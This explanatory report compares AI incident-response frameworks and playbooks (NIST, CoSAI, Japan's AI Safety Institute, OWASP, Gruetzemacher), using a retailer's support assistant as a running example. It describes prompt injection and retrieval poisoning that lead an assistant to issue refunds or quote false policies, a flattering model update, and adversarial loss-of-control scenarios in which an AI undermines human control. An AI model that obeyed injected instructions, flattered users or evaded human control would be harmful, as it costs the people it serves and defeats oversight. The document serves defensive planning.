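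Revision 3 covers how to handle the remaining risk, but under Identify rather than Recover. It lists four responses to a risk: accept it, mitigate it, transfer part of it, or avoid it. The retailer could mitigate the refund risk with the order-number check and avoid the address risk by removing the assistant's access to customer records. It could then record the model's remaining weakness as an accepted risk and name a manager responsible for it. This departs from the wording of RC.RP-05, but it is more honest than recording that nobody found a root cause.

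### Nelson's questions about an update

At NIST's workshop in May 2026, Nelson, Revision 3's lead author, asked which example incidents would justify new guidance in SP 800-61. He also asked what the guidance should tell its current readers about incidents in which only the attacker uses AI. Those readers are incident response teams at every organisation, and Revision 3 does not assume that they use AI.

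Nelson described three roles that AI can have in an incident, the last two of which can serve either side:

- It can be the victim or target, as when somebody attacks the support assistant.
- It can be a deceiver, writing better phishing emails for an attacker or helping a defender run a decoy system.
- It can be a force-multiplier, carrying out a whole attack campaign by itself or helping a defender detect intrusions.

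If only the attacker uses AI, there is little reason to rewrite the outcomes. In the case of the clerk's stolen password, the handlers would do the same work against an AI agent as against a person. They might have far less time, which would favour the automatic containment that Revision 3 already suggests. Nelson pointed out that the Thwart part of the Cyber AI Profile has its own readers, so NIST would also have to decide which document should include any such advice.

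The case for new guidance is stronger when AI is the target. The refunds caused by prompt injection would make a good example incident, because the retailer could meet every recovery outcome within its control and still restore a model with the same weakness. OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users would be an even harder test of the guidance, but it fits none of Nelson's three roles. New guidance limited to cybersecurity incidents would exclude it, along with the 500 refund promises the support assistant made by chance.

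NIST could publish much of the new content on the website for SP 800-61 without another revision. The recommendation to remediate root causes before production use is part of Revision 3, so changing it would take a new version. The outcome it falls under, verifying the integrity of restored assets, comes from the CSF, so NIST would have to change the CSF to reword it.

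## Published AI incident response playbooks

NIST left detailed procedures out of Revision 3, so the retailer has to find them elsewhere or write its own. Since mid-2025, several organisations have published documents on AI incidents, with titles that include "framework", "guide" and "approach book". According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, very few security organisations have a documented response to an AI-specific scenario, such as discovering that someone has been exploiting a prompt injection against a live assistant for three weeks.

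### Policies, frameworks and playbooks

A policy states what an organisation requires and who has authority, for example that the duty manager may switch off the refund tool. A framework lists activities or outcomes for incidents in general, as Revision 3 does with "Incidents are contained". A playbook gives the ordered steps for one named scenario.

A playbook step is detailed enough if a competent person on duty can carry it out without having to interpret it. The step usually needs to specify a trigger, a person to act, an action on a particular part of the system, and a way to tell whether it worked. For the support assistant, a step might read: "If the refund tool issues a refund without a valid order number, the on-call engineer revokes the tool's credential and confirms that a test refund fails." An instruction to "isolate the affected component" would leave the engineer to decide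 which component that is.

An outside body couldn't write that step, because it doesn't know the retailer's staff or payment system. It is fairer to ask whether a team could use a published document's steps after filling in names and settings, or would have to devise the procedure itself. A document's title doesn't reliably show whether it meets this test. CISA's AI playbook, for example, is mainly about how organisations share information.

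### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

The framework that CoSAI published on 27 October 2025 comes closest to passing, because it contains both general advice and sample playbooks. Under the framework, every playbook should include a description of the incident type and its signs, criteria for judging severity, a checklist of immediate containment actions, detailed steps for eradication and recovery, and pre-approved messages.

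CoSAI sorts incidents in two ways. Its executive summary has four groups: performance failures, security vulnerabilities, fairness and bias incidents, and misuse. The main text has five, based on whether the incident concerns data, the model, its deployment, the infrastructure or interactions with users. Handlers are supposed to use the five groups when they first assess an incident, but those groups suit attacks better than accidents. For example, the support assistant's false refund promises would fit "Unexpected/Harmful Outputs" in the summary, but the main text has only near matches, such as somebody exploiting a model's hallucinations to cause harm.

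CoSAI's framework cites Revision 3, but its detailed workflow uses Revision 2's four phases. It is clearer than Revision 3 about who does what. In its example, an incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline. An AI engineer carries out both, and lawyers advise on taking the model offline.

For containment, CoSAI matches actions to the way a system is built:

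- For a basic language model, it suggests checking inputs, filtering content and reducing the temperature, a setting that controls how much the output varies.
- If the model has memory, responders should clear it and isolate sessions.
- If the model uses a retrieval store, they should quarantine the data source and check what the system retrieves.
- With an agent, they should disable tools, tighten authorisation and check that the agent has no more permissions than it needs.
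- For an agent with a retrieval store, they should combine these strategies and pay particular attention to the interfaces between parts.

The support assistant has both a retrieval store and a refund tool, so it belongs in the last group, which has the least detailed advice. The two entries before it would be more useful to the retailer. "Disable tools" is almost ready to use once someone specifies which tools to disable and how. Reducing the temperature seems less useful, because if the assistant has retrieved a false returns policy, less varied output may only make it repeat that policy more consistently.

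### Playbooks that software can read

CoSAI writes its sample playbooks in CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations), a format from the standards body OASIS. A CACAO playbook is a structured file that lists the steps of a response, their order, and the people or programs that carry them out. An action step can contain a command for a computer or an instruction for a person. Other steps test a condition, repeat an action, run several actions at once or start another playbook. A company can digitally sign the file and share it, and a partner can then check where it came from and run it on different tools.

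This would be useful for AI incidents because a provider could send the same procedure to thousands of deployers. But five of CoSAI's six samples contain no commands. They also rely on a "decision" step that isn't in CoSAI's own list of CACAO step types, so software that follows the standard would probably reject them.

The remaining sample, for detecting poisoned training data, does contain commands. They run a notebook (a file of executable code) that checks for odd labels and shifts in the data, with an anomaly threshold of 0.85. A person then reviews the scores. However, the sample includes only the notebook's file name, not its code, and it ends once the reviewer has judged how likely poisoning is. The retailer could use all six samples as checklists but could not run them automatically.

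### One sample, step by step

The sample closest to the support assistant covers Poison-RAG, a research attack on recommendation systems that look items up in a retrieval store. The attacker needs no access to the model and changes only an item's tags, which help the system find it. According to CoSAI's summary of the research, hiding a popular item this way is easier than promoting an obscure one.

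Suppose the retailer lets outside sellers add pages to its help documents. One seller tags its own returns page as the shop's general returns policy, and the support assistant begins quoting that seller's terms to everybody. CoSAI's playbook has seven steps:

1. A program inspects new tags for suspicious meanings and for their likely effect on what users see.
2. If it finds nothing suspicious, the playbook ends. Otherwise, the response continues.
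3. The system temporarily removes the page from the search index, so the assistant can no longer retrieve it.
4. An alert goes to the staff who look after tags, with the flagged tags and their scores.
5. A member of staff reviews the tags and removes, revises or approves them.
6. The system regenerates the embeddings and refreshes the index for the approved items.
7. Someone records the attempt in the security log and marks it for long-term monitoring.

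Quarantining a document before human review is sensible because losing one of 40,000 help documents for an afternoon does little harm, even if the alarm was false. A team could build most of these steps after choosing its own tools and a threshold for "suspicious".

The omissions are more serious. The playbook rebuilds the index without saving a copy, although CoSAI's general workflow calls for preserving the state of the database first. It has no step for testing the fix by asking the assistant a returns question, although the same workflow recommends trying to reproduce the attack. It also doesn't include finding or contacting the shoppers who received the wrong terms. The detector reads only tags, so it would miss a false sentence on a correctly tagged page.

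Only one of CoSAI's six sample playbooks includes a step for notifying customers and regulators. It covers the theft of cloud credentials, as in the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, and isn't about AI. The other five cover attacks on AI systems. CoSAI also tells organisations to keep playbooks for bias and drift but supplies none, and it has no sample for a chatbot that invents a policy unprompted.

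### Observability and controllability

In Japan, the AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) addresses the problem that staff who cannot tell which part of an AI system has failed may have to shut down the whole system. The institute proposes the AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS), which assesses a system by its observability and controllability. Observability is how well staff can monitor the system's internal state, its data flows and the basis for its decisions in real time. Controllability is how well they can limit the effects of the system's behavior as the situation requires.

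The institute links observability to detection and analysis, and controllability to containment, eradication and recovery. It attributes these phases to Revision 3, though they are Revision 2's. AI-IRS has no numerical scale, and instead places a system in one of four groups:

| | Staff can control it | Staff cannot control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff can observe it** | Ideal: they can contain a failure quickly and narrowly | Limited control: they can see a failure but not intervene |
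| **Staff cannot observe it** | Limited observation: they cannot find the cause, so they tend to switch off too much | Unmanaged: they can do neither |

The support assistant would fall into more than one group. The retailer can log every payment the refund tool makes and can disable the tool, so the tool is close to the ideal. It can stop using the rented model but can't see what the provider has changed inside it, so the model falls under limited observation. The retailer would therefore learn more by rating each part separately than by rating the whole assistant. For instance, if it found that it couldn't trace an answer to a help document, it could start logging retrievals before it needed the logs.

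One of the institute's hypothetical scenarios closely resembles the running example. An attacker hides an instruction in a company's FAQ data, and at 2 p.m. its call-centre AI starts telling customers that all returns are free. In the unmanaged version, return requests overwhelm the warehouse, the model's developer and the firm that fine-tuned it both report finding no fault, and the company suspends its AI. In the ideal version, monitoring detects the edit, the system switches to a backup FAQ and service continues. Because the institute wrote both outcomes, the scenario illustrates what AI-IRS is meant to do but is not evidence that it works.

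The institute also wants an AI, the "Incident Judge", to infer the cause of a failure and choose the smallest sufficient containment action from a list of approved measures. This could be much faster than having a person decide and might avoid a full shutdown. However, CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI tools used in an investigation. If the Incident Judge read the attacker's message in the logs, it might follow it too. The approved list would limit what a manipulated judge could do, but the judge could still take no action.

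AI-IRS is a framework by the test above, and the institute presents it as one, leaving procedures to later guides. The document's only decision flow is a set of five questions for a chief AI officer. If every answer is "yes", the next step is full-scale consideration of adopting the concept.

### OWASP's guide for practitioners

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that gives advice on software security, released its *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* in 2025. An expert panel wrote it for security practitioners in general, the people who would handle an incident, and did not assume that they know much about generative AI.

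OWASP wrote in its July 2025 guide that no definition of an AI incident was widely accepted at the time (quoted in Mayer Brown, a law firm, 2026). It offers criteria for telling AI incidents from ordinary security incidents at each layer of an AI system, along with a quick reference guide. These could help the person who takes the first call at the retailer and doesn't yet know whether an attack caused the 40 strange refunds.

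The guide's examples are broader than CoSAI's samples. They include an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a data leak through OpenAI's Operator agent, but also a case in which Air Canada had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot invented a refund policy. That case closely resembles the support assistant's false promises.

A small firm might prefer to start with something shorter, such as the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's web page on what to log in a system built on a language model and how to triage and contain an incident.

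### Plans for a loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) presents a plan for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The paper covers only catastrophic cases. It would not apply to a support assistant that a retailer can switch off at any time. An agent that deletes the retailer's order database would not qualify either, because the retailer could still revoke the agent's credential.

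Gruetzemacher extends several recent proposals. One is a framework for emergency preparedness and response by Somani and colleagues (2025) at the research institute RAND, which stresses organisations' readiness and coordination among the many parties involved. Another, a playbook from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, supplied the idea of classifying incidents.

The main addition is to match containment to the cause. An accidental loss of control arises from the wider system, for example when many agents interact faster than people can supervise them. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic measures set up beforehand and easy to reset, like trading halts on a stock exchange. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI deliberately undermines human control. In response, people authorise progressively stronger measures and maintain them until they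 have verified that the threat is gone.

Responses to accidents and to adversarial incidents each have three levels of severity. At the lowest, an organisation might use kill switches and human checkpoints for an accident, or isolate and monitor an adversarial system. The middle level includes cutting off networks and computing power, in some cases across a country. At the highest level of an adversarial incident, governments would shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic harm to prevent human extinction or a comparable disaster. Responders have to neutralise the threat before anyone relaxes these measures, because a dormant copy of the AI could restart.

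Choosing between circuit-breakers and a power shutdown depends on knowing whether an AI is acting deliberately, but Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework and argues that the response should work even if both are poor. This is plausible for circuit-breakers, because a mistaken halt is brief and reversible, but hard to accept for a power shutdown, because a false alarm would cause a catastrophe.

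### The documents compared

| Document | Main audience | Failures covered | Who acts | Could a team carry out a step as written? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI, October 2025 | Security teams, engineers and managers | Mostly attacks; the summary adds drift, bias and misuse | Incident commander, AI engineers, lawyers and communications staff | Some, after adding tools and thresholds; the automation needs rewriting |
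| AI Safety Institute, January 2026 | Executives, response teams and policymakers | Unexpected AI behavior beyond what an organisation or society will tolerate | The organisation's staff, with an AI that selects containment actions | No; procedures are to follow |
| OWASP, July 2025 | Security practitioners | Attacks on generative AI, and failures such as a misleading chatbot | Security practitioners | The guidance is general, so a team has to add its own systems and contacts |
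| Gruetzemacher, 2026 | Policymakers and emergency planners | Catastrophic loss of control, accidental or adversarial | Organisations at the lowest level, then governments and international bodies | No; it names types of measure that governments would have to authorise and build |

The documents are more useful to the retailer in combination. It could use AI-IRS to find the parts it cannot observe or control, OWASP's criteria to make the first diagnosis, and CoSAI's samples as drafts. It would still have to write its own playbook for false promises to customers.

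### What organisations did after real incidents

Published advice may differ from what organisations do. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) studied reported responses to AI incidents in 9,705 entries from three public databases, using one news article per entry. The entries came from the AI Incident Database (1,200), the AIAAIC repository (1,478) and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor (7,027).

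The researchers used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract every post-incident action reported in each article. It found none in 2,803 entries, some of which did not describe an AI incident. A formatting fault removed nine more, leaving 6,893 entries to classify. The model gave each up to five labels from a list of 32 types of response. The researchers had adapted 23 of these types from an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk and added nine, including court action, compensation and denial.

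The shares below are ranges across the three databases. An entry can appear in several rows.

| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police, regulators or governments | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system or its use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation or restrictions on sale | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

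These figures reflect news coverage as much as companies' behavior. Journalists are more likely to hear about lawsuits and fines than about an engineer quietly restoring an earlier prompt, so the first row is probably too high and the third too low. The figure for denial is probably also too low, because companies that stay silent rarely make the news. An incident can also appear in more than one database.

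The labels also involve some judgement. When two people independently labelled 300 entries, their labels overlapped by 0.66 on a scale where 1 means identical. The model's labels overlapped more with each person's, at 0.76 and 0.81. In a separate check of 375 extracted statements, 86.7% were faithful to the article.

Even with these biases, the study exposes a weakness in the playbooks. Outside authorities often take part in a response and may decide when containment starts. After a data breach in 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done to comply. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it that spring after fixing several of the violations. CoSAI's general advice covers regulators and legal counsel, but four of its five AI samples end with a log entry, and the fifth ends with a person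 reviewing anomaly scores. A deployer's playbook should also include the lawyer's phone number and a message for affected customers.

### Whether playbooks improve a response

Popchanovska and colleagues recorded what companies reportedly did. They did not record whether it reduced harm or check whether companies kept their promises, so their study can't show whether organisations with playbooks did better.

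*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks incident response frameworks and playbooks third on its list of AI security projects by estimated cost-effectiveness. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored the importance of possible projects. Seven other experts estimated the effort each would take, and researchers counted the existing work. The paper estimates cost-effectiveness by dividing importance by effort, and again by the number of existing projects plus one. Frameworks and playbooks had the fourth-highest raw score, but a higher-scoring project had been moved to the list of most important projects.

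Playbooks earned that rank less for their importance than because the experts thought them fairly easy to produce and the researchers found relatively little existing work. They scored 11.5 for importance, well below the 35.2 of the tenth project on the importance list. The scale also widened the differences between ratings, counting a top rating as 100, the next as 10 and the middle one as 1. A panel of twelve with one top rating, three in the next grade and eight in the middle would average exactly 11.5. With so few people scoring, one more top rating could have changed the result considerably.

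No published study appears to compare AI incident responses with and without a playbook. Gekker and colleagues want standard playbooks validated through studies and exercises before organisations adopt them widely. The Capital One breach is a reason for that caution, although it was an ordinary cloud incident. According to CoSAI, the bank had formally adopted NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and had logs of the intrusion, but it learned from an outsider that the data of more than 106 million people had been stolen.

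The retailer could run a small test. It could plant a false returns page in a copy of the support assistant, give one team the playbook and another only the general response plan, and measure how long each team takes to stop the wrong answers and how many of the affected test conversations it finds. Results from two teams would show little about playbooks in general, but the exercise might reveal practical problems, such as nobody on the night shift having permission to edit the index.

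## Preparing inventories, bills of materials and shutoff plans

If nobody on the retailer's night shift may edit the search index, even a good playbook has to wait until morning. Preparation means settling such matters before an incident. One way to judge it is to ask whether the person who takes the first call about the support assistant could answer five questions within an hour:

- What is running?
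- What does it consist of?
- What can it reach?
- Who may stop it?
- What takes over when it stops?

The help desk could probably have answered all five questions about the clerk's infected workstation, but the answers for the support assistant are spread among developers, the payments team and the model's provider, and some may not be written down anywhere.

### Which systems exist

An inventory lists the systems an organisation runs, while an AI bill of materials lists what one of those systems contains. The retailer's inventory might list the support assistant, a product recommender and a tool that drafts job adverts, with an owner for each. If the assistant failed, a responder would use the inventory to find its owner, then the assistant's bill of materials to see which model, prompt and documents it was using.

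The retailer may already have part of an inventory because it takes card payments. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, note that the payment card industry's security standard requires a list of custom software and the third-party components inside it, without prescribing a format. They suggest that similar rules for AI could extend to models and data.

Unregistered systems are the hardest to list. *SoK*, a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), uses the term "shadow AI" for tools that staff use without approval or documentation, for instance to write code or troubleshoot. A survey of department heads would probably miss these tools, but expense claims and the list of active access keys might reveal more of them.

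### A bill of materials for the support assistant

The AI field adopted bills of materials from ordinary software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) compares a bill of materials to an ingredients list. When somebody finds a flaw in a widely used component, a firm can search its lists instead of inspecting every product.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance in May 2026 on bills of materials for AI systems. It groups 50 elements into seven clusters, which cover the bill of materials itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators.

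The guidance does not prescribe a file format. The two common formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. Ecma International published CycloneDX version 1.7 as an international standard, *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). The shortened entry below has invented values and mostly uses fields described in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 12,
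  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
    "component": { "type": "application", "name": "support-assistant", "version": "3.4" }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "returns-fine-tune",
      "version": "7",
      "supplier": { "name": "Example Model Provider" },
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "rented-base-model", "version": "2026-09-15" }
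        ]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": { "datasets": [ { "ref": "returns-chats" } ] },
        "considerations": { "technicalLimitations": [ "May promise refunds outside the policy" ] }
      },
      "properties": [
        { "name": "retailer:weights-hash", "value": "unknown" },
        { "name": "retailer:base-training-data", "value": "unknown" }
      ]
    },
    { "type": "data", "bom-ref": "returns-chats", "name": "Past returns chats", "version": "2026-08-30" },
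    { "type": "data", "name": "Help documents", "version": "2026-12-01" },
    { "type": "data", "name": "System prompt", "version": "41" }
  ],
  "services": [ { "name": "refund-tool", "authenticated": true } ]
}
```

This is the twelfth bill of materials, because CISA recommends a new one for every version of the software. The "pedigree" field identifies the base model that was fine-tuned, and the "datasets" field points to the chats the retailer used for training. The help documents are listed by date instead of version number because staff change them daily.

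The two "unknown" values are deliberate. The G7 group advises an author who cannot access the model file to record its hash as unknown. CISA also wants authors to state whether they lack a piece of information or are withholding it. The retailer lacks information that the provider may be withholding, since many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, according to Friedman and Leiserson. Friedman and Leiserson would still keep these fields in a minimum standard and mark the gaps as "known unknowns", partly in the hope of shifting norms towards disclosure.

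The retailer would have a different problem with SPDX. According to nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, the format for AI packages requires a supplier, version, purpose, release time and download location, but a rented model has no download location that the retailer could enter.

There is no general agreement yet on a minimum set of fields. Friedman and Leiserson argue that the G7 list can't serve as a baseline, because it isn't mandatory and some elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. They propose starting with a shorter list that identifies each model and dataset, its supplier, its licence and a way to verify it. That seems the better starting point for a retailer, because a responder needs version numbers during an incident much more than the skewness of a dataset, which is among the G7 group's examples.

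### What a bill of materials cannot show

If the provider adjusts the rented model on a Tuesday but keeps the same version name, the retailer's list will not show the change. If wrong refund promises begin that afternoon, the list will lead responders to suspect the retailer's own recent changes, such as an edit to the system prompt, instead of the provider's adjustment.

A downloaded model would not have this problem. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* recommends identifying a model from a public repository by its commit hash, a code that identifies the exact set of files. With a rented model, the retailer has to rely on what the provider tells it. It can choose a dated version if the provider offers one, and ask for a contract that requires notice of any change. CISA accepts that hosted software is hard to list because it changes so often that a new document for each change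 might overwhelm both the provider and the customer.

Gaps in the list also weaken its main use. CISA intends the list to let a firm rule out a newly reported flaw if the affected component isn't on it. If researchers discovered that somebody had poisoned a popular public dataset, the retailer wouldn't find that dataset on its list, even though the base model might have been trained on it. The "unknown" entry would at least remind the responder to ask the provider.

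Even a complete list would describe the parts but not how they behave together. Friedman and Leiserson note that a system can start an agent for one task, lend it authority to use outside services, and shut it down afterward. A list the retailer made in the morning would not include an agent started later that day.

The example entry also gives little information about what the assistant can reach. It records that the refund tool requires a login, but not how much the tool can pay or whose approval it needs. The G7 group considered an element for an AI system's autonomy, which it thought could help in assessing the damage from a compromise, but left it out, noting that jurisdictions might address autonomy differently. SPDX has an optional field for autonomy. According to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 Coming Soon*, the next version, planned for autumn 2026, will record which tools an agent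 may call, where it needs human approval and what observers have seen it do. A retailer using CycloneDX 1.7 should keep a separate record of permissions.

### Amazon's three preparations

That separate record is close to the first recommendation in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026). Saul runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers during security incidents. In his experience, the customers who respond fastest to incidents involving AI have prepared better for non-human identities, telemetry and containment decisions, rather than having more tools or larger teams. This is a practitioner's judgement without figures, though his team sees incidents at many companies.

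A non-human identity is an account or credential that software uses to prove its identity to other software. Saul lists six kinds that AI systems create: service accounts, API keys, OAuth tokens (which let one application act on a user's behalf in another), trust between agents, credentials for data pipelines, and the secrets used by the software that coordinates the system's parts. He finds that these never appear in responders' inventories, so after a compromise nobody can tell what the intruder could reach or how to cut off access. He recommends recording each identity's permissions, normal behavior, supported business function and human owner, and a tested procedure for revoking it.

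The business functions that a shutoff would stop are easy to overlook. Suppose a developer gave the assistant's refund tool the same payment credential that the shop's returns desk uses. Revoking it would stop the assistant's refunds within minutes, but it would also prevent staff from paying refunds. If the retailer discovers this in a drill, it can issue a second credential, but during an incident the engineer on call must choose between letting strange refunds continue and closing the returns desk.

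Saul points out that investigators will have no telemetry from before an incident unless someone was already collecting it. He suggests a reference card that links each business function to the questions an investigator would ask and the log needed to answer them.

Saul's advice on containment comes from watching customers improvise. Killing an agent can corrupt data in the systems that depend on it, and returning to an earlier model can break services built on the newer one. Containment then does more damage than the attacker. Saul therefore wants a decision tree for each component, prepared with engineers and business owners. Each tree should list the available actions, what each would cost the business, and who may accept that cost. He suggests starting with a single system, which makes the work manageable for a small firm.

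### In-Q-Tel's rule

Brennen's guidance from In-Q-Tel goes further by requiring a short-term containment plan for every AI system before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks and somebody has to decide what to do with the system in the meantime.

A shutoff plan has to work even when no one has diagnosed the failure, and it has to be sustainable. Asking the returns staff to work late is reasonable for one night, but not for three weeks.

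The plan for one system sits under a wider incident response policy, which Brennen thinks should address nine topics:

1. who takes part in the response;
2. who makes decisions during an incident;
3. how to triage AI incidents;
4. standard procedures for reproducing and verifying an incident;
5. when to watch a suspicious system and when to intervene;
6. how to preserve the chain of custody, the record of who has handled the affected systems and data;
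7. how to communicate during and after the incident;
8. who is accountable for the response;
9. who will revise the policies over time.

A tired engineer shouldn't have to decide alone whether to keep watching an attack or intervene. Leaving the refund tool on for another hour might reveal how the attacker works, but the retailer would lose money in the meantime. A policy could set a limit, such as intervening as soon as money starts leaving the company.

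Tying the plan to deployment makes it easier to enforce, since a manager can refuse to launch a system without one. But the plan can become outdated when the system changes after launch. If the support assistant began by answering questions and gained the refund tool six months later, its original plan would not cover payments. The retailer would do better to treat each new tool as a new deployment.

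### The parts of a working shutoff

The retailer can rely on turning off the support assistant only if somebody has the authority to do it, the mechanism works, staff have tested a fallback, and the retailer knows how long the shutoff takes to take effect. The table lists the retailer's arrangements for a partial and a full shutoff, with illustrative times.

| | Refund tool only | Whole assistant |
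|---|---|---|
| Authority | Engineer on call, without asking anyone | Duty manager, or the engineer if the manager doesn't answer within 15 minutes |
| Mechanism | Revoke the tool's own payment credential | Replace the chat window with a contact form |
| Fallback | Returns desk handles refunds | Staff take urgent cases; help pages stay online |
| Time to effect | 5 minutes, plus any payments already in the queue | 10 minutes, including chats already open |

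Getting permission to shut off a system often takes longer than shutting it off. If the assistant pays 40 strange refunds over eight hours, it pays about five an hour. If an engineer notices at midnight but can't reach a manager until 3 a.m., the assistant pays about 15 more refunds during the wait. It pays less than one in the five minutes it takes to revoke the credential. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* says an organisation has to agree on its shutoff measures before it needs them, from restricting particular users or features to shutting down the model.

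A shutoff mechanism should work even if the model doesn't follow instructions. Revoking the credential the model uses to issue refunds stops them whatever the model does. Adding "do not issue refunds" to the system prompt may reduce the payments, but a model that has already failed to follow its instructions may fail to follow that one too.

Drills can test these parts separately. In-Q-Tel runs 60-minute role-play exercises about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. These are a good way to find out whether managers agree on who is in charge, but they won't show whether the contact form works. For that, the retailer has to switch the assistant off during a quiet hour and time how long the last chat takes to end.

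The EU AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can, where appropriate and proportionate, intervene or interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Like the Act's other high-risk rules, these duties have not yet taken effect, and they would probably not cover the support assistant.

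The phrase "safe state" matters because stopping is not always safe. For example, a system that is halfway through moving patients between wards should finish or undo the transfer. But Article 14 sets no time limit for the stop to take effect and does not require the deployer to have a manual substitute ready. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans only as one way to make a system robust. A company could therefore meet the stop requirement and still have no way to do the system's work once it stops.

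### When people depend on the system

Some systems do so much useful work that shutting them off would itself cause harm. Thapa and colleagues say that critical infrastructure, such as power and water, must run continuously and can tolerate little failure, whereas much AI security research assumes engineers can evaluate a system offline. Responders who fear causing an outage may also wait too long to shut a system off.

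Whether an organisation can realistically fall back on reduced or manual operation depends on its capacity. Suppose a retailer's support assistant handles 5,000 conversations a day, and the retailer has 20 staff who can each handle 60. Staff could take 1,200 conversations, or 24% of the load, so a full shutoff would leave 3,800 shoppers a day with only the help pages. But if one conversation in five concerns a return, staff could take all 1,000 of those while the assistant kept answering questions about delivery times. This partial shutoff is clearly better for a fault confined to refunds, but a fault that leaks addresses in any conversation would require a full shutoff, despite the effect on those 3,800 shoppers.

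Manual operation also depends on people who still know how to do the work. Thapa and colleagues imagine an electricity operator whose AI assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid, and recommends an unsafe switching action after an attacker tampers with one of its sources. If the operator turned off the assistant, its engineers would still have the manuals. They could carry on safely if they had practised using the manuals themselves, but perhaps not if they had relied on the assistant for two years. Switching to a second AI model might not be safe either, because it could read the same corrupted source.

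The objection is therefore a good argument against abrupt, total shutoffs, but not against preparing to shut a system down. Organisations that depend on a system need this preparation most, because a provider's outage could remove it without warning. Where no tolerable fallback exists, Thapa and colleagues' idea of "bounded deployment" is more useful than a better off switch. It means limiting from the start what the AI may do and connect to, requiring human approval for consequential actions, and having a way to roll them back. For example, if the grid assistant can only recommend switching actions, engineers can stop following its advice without cutting the power.

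## Detecting a failure and declaring an incident

A plan for shutting off the support assistant helps only once somebody knows the assistant is failing. The first sign may be a single complaint from a shopper who says the assistant promised a refund that the returns desk refused. Before declaring an incident, the retailer has to find out what happened and decide whether it is serious enough.

### From a complaint to a declaration

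The complaint is a signal, which suggests a problem but doesn't prove one. An alert from a filter or a jump in refund payments would also be a signal. If the returns desk confirms that it turned the shopper away, the retailer has an adverse event. Its cause is still unknown, because the shopper may have misread the answer or used a fake copy of the site. The retailer has a confirmed failure once a handler finds the conversation in the logs and sees that the assistant promised a refund that the returns policy doesn't allow. The failure becomes a declared incident, and the formal response begins, when someone with authority judges that it meets criteria the retailer wrote in advance.

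Revision 3 defines only two of these terms, adverse event and incident. Nelson and colleagues recommend, under the outcome on declaring incidents (DE.AE-08), applying incident criteria to the "known and assumed characteristics" of the activity and considering known false positives. A team can therefore declare an incident before it has confirmed a failure. This is sensible when a shopper reports seeing a stranger's address, because more addresses could leak while the team looks for proof. With a disputed refund, the team loses little by checking the logs for ten minutes first.

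Nelson and colleagues also want organisations to give outsiders a way to report possible incidents and to take those reports seriously. These reports are especially useful for a chatbot because shoppers read all of its answers, while staff read very few.

### The records that each step needs

Attacks written in ordinary language may leave no trace in network logs. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the Playbook Breaks* that when an attacker manipulates a chatbot into revealing another user's data, the network logs show a normal, successful request. Responders therefore need telemetry from the AI system itself. The table shows how the main fields that CoSAI lists apply to the support assistant.

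| Record | What a handler can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Prompt and output | Whether the assistant promised the refund, and whether the shopper's message tried to manipulate it |
| Model version | Whether the failures began when the model changed |
| Retrieved documents | Whether a false help page supplied the answer |
| Tool calls | Whether the assistant paid any money, and how much |
| Identity and session | Whether 40 strange refunds went to 40 shoppers or to one |

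The prompt and output are usually enough to confirm a failure. The other records help explain it and show how serious it is. They are most useful when a shared identifier links them, so a handler can follow one shopper's message to the help page the system retrieved and the payment that followed.

A retailer that accepts the default settings may not have the text of a conversation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* is a draft standard for recording calls to AI models. It requires the model's name and a conversation identifier where they are available, and recommends recording the length of the input and output. Prompts, outputs and system prompts are optional because they may contain personal or other sensitive information. With those settings, a handler could see that the assistant answered at 2:14 p.m. but not what it promised. The standard also has separate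 fields for the model the retailer requested and the model that responded, which could reveal some changes on the provider's side.

### What privacy rules and contracts remove

Privacy rules limit the records the retailer keeps, and a zero-retention contract removes the provider's copy. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend treating conversation logs as archives of sensitive data, with strict access controls, time limits and masking where feasible. But masking can destroy evidence. If the software deletes every address from the logs, a handler can't confirm that the assistant revealed one. Replacing each address with a consistent code would at least show that the address in the answer was not the shopper's own.

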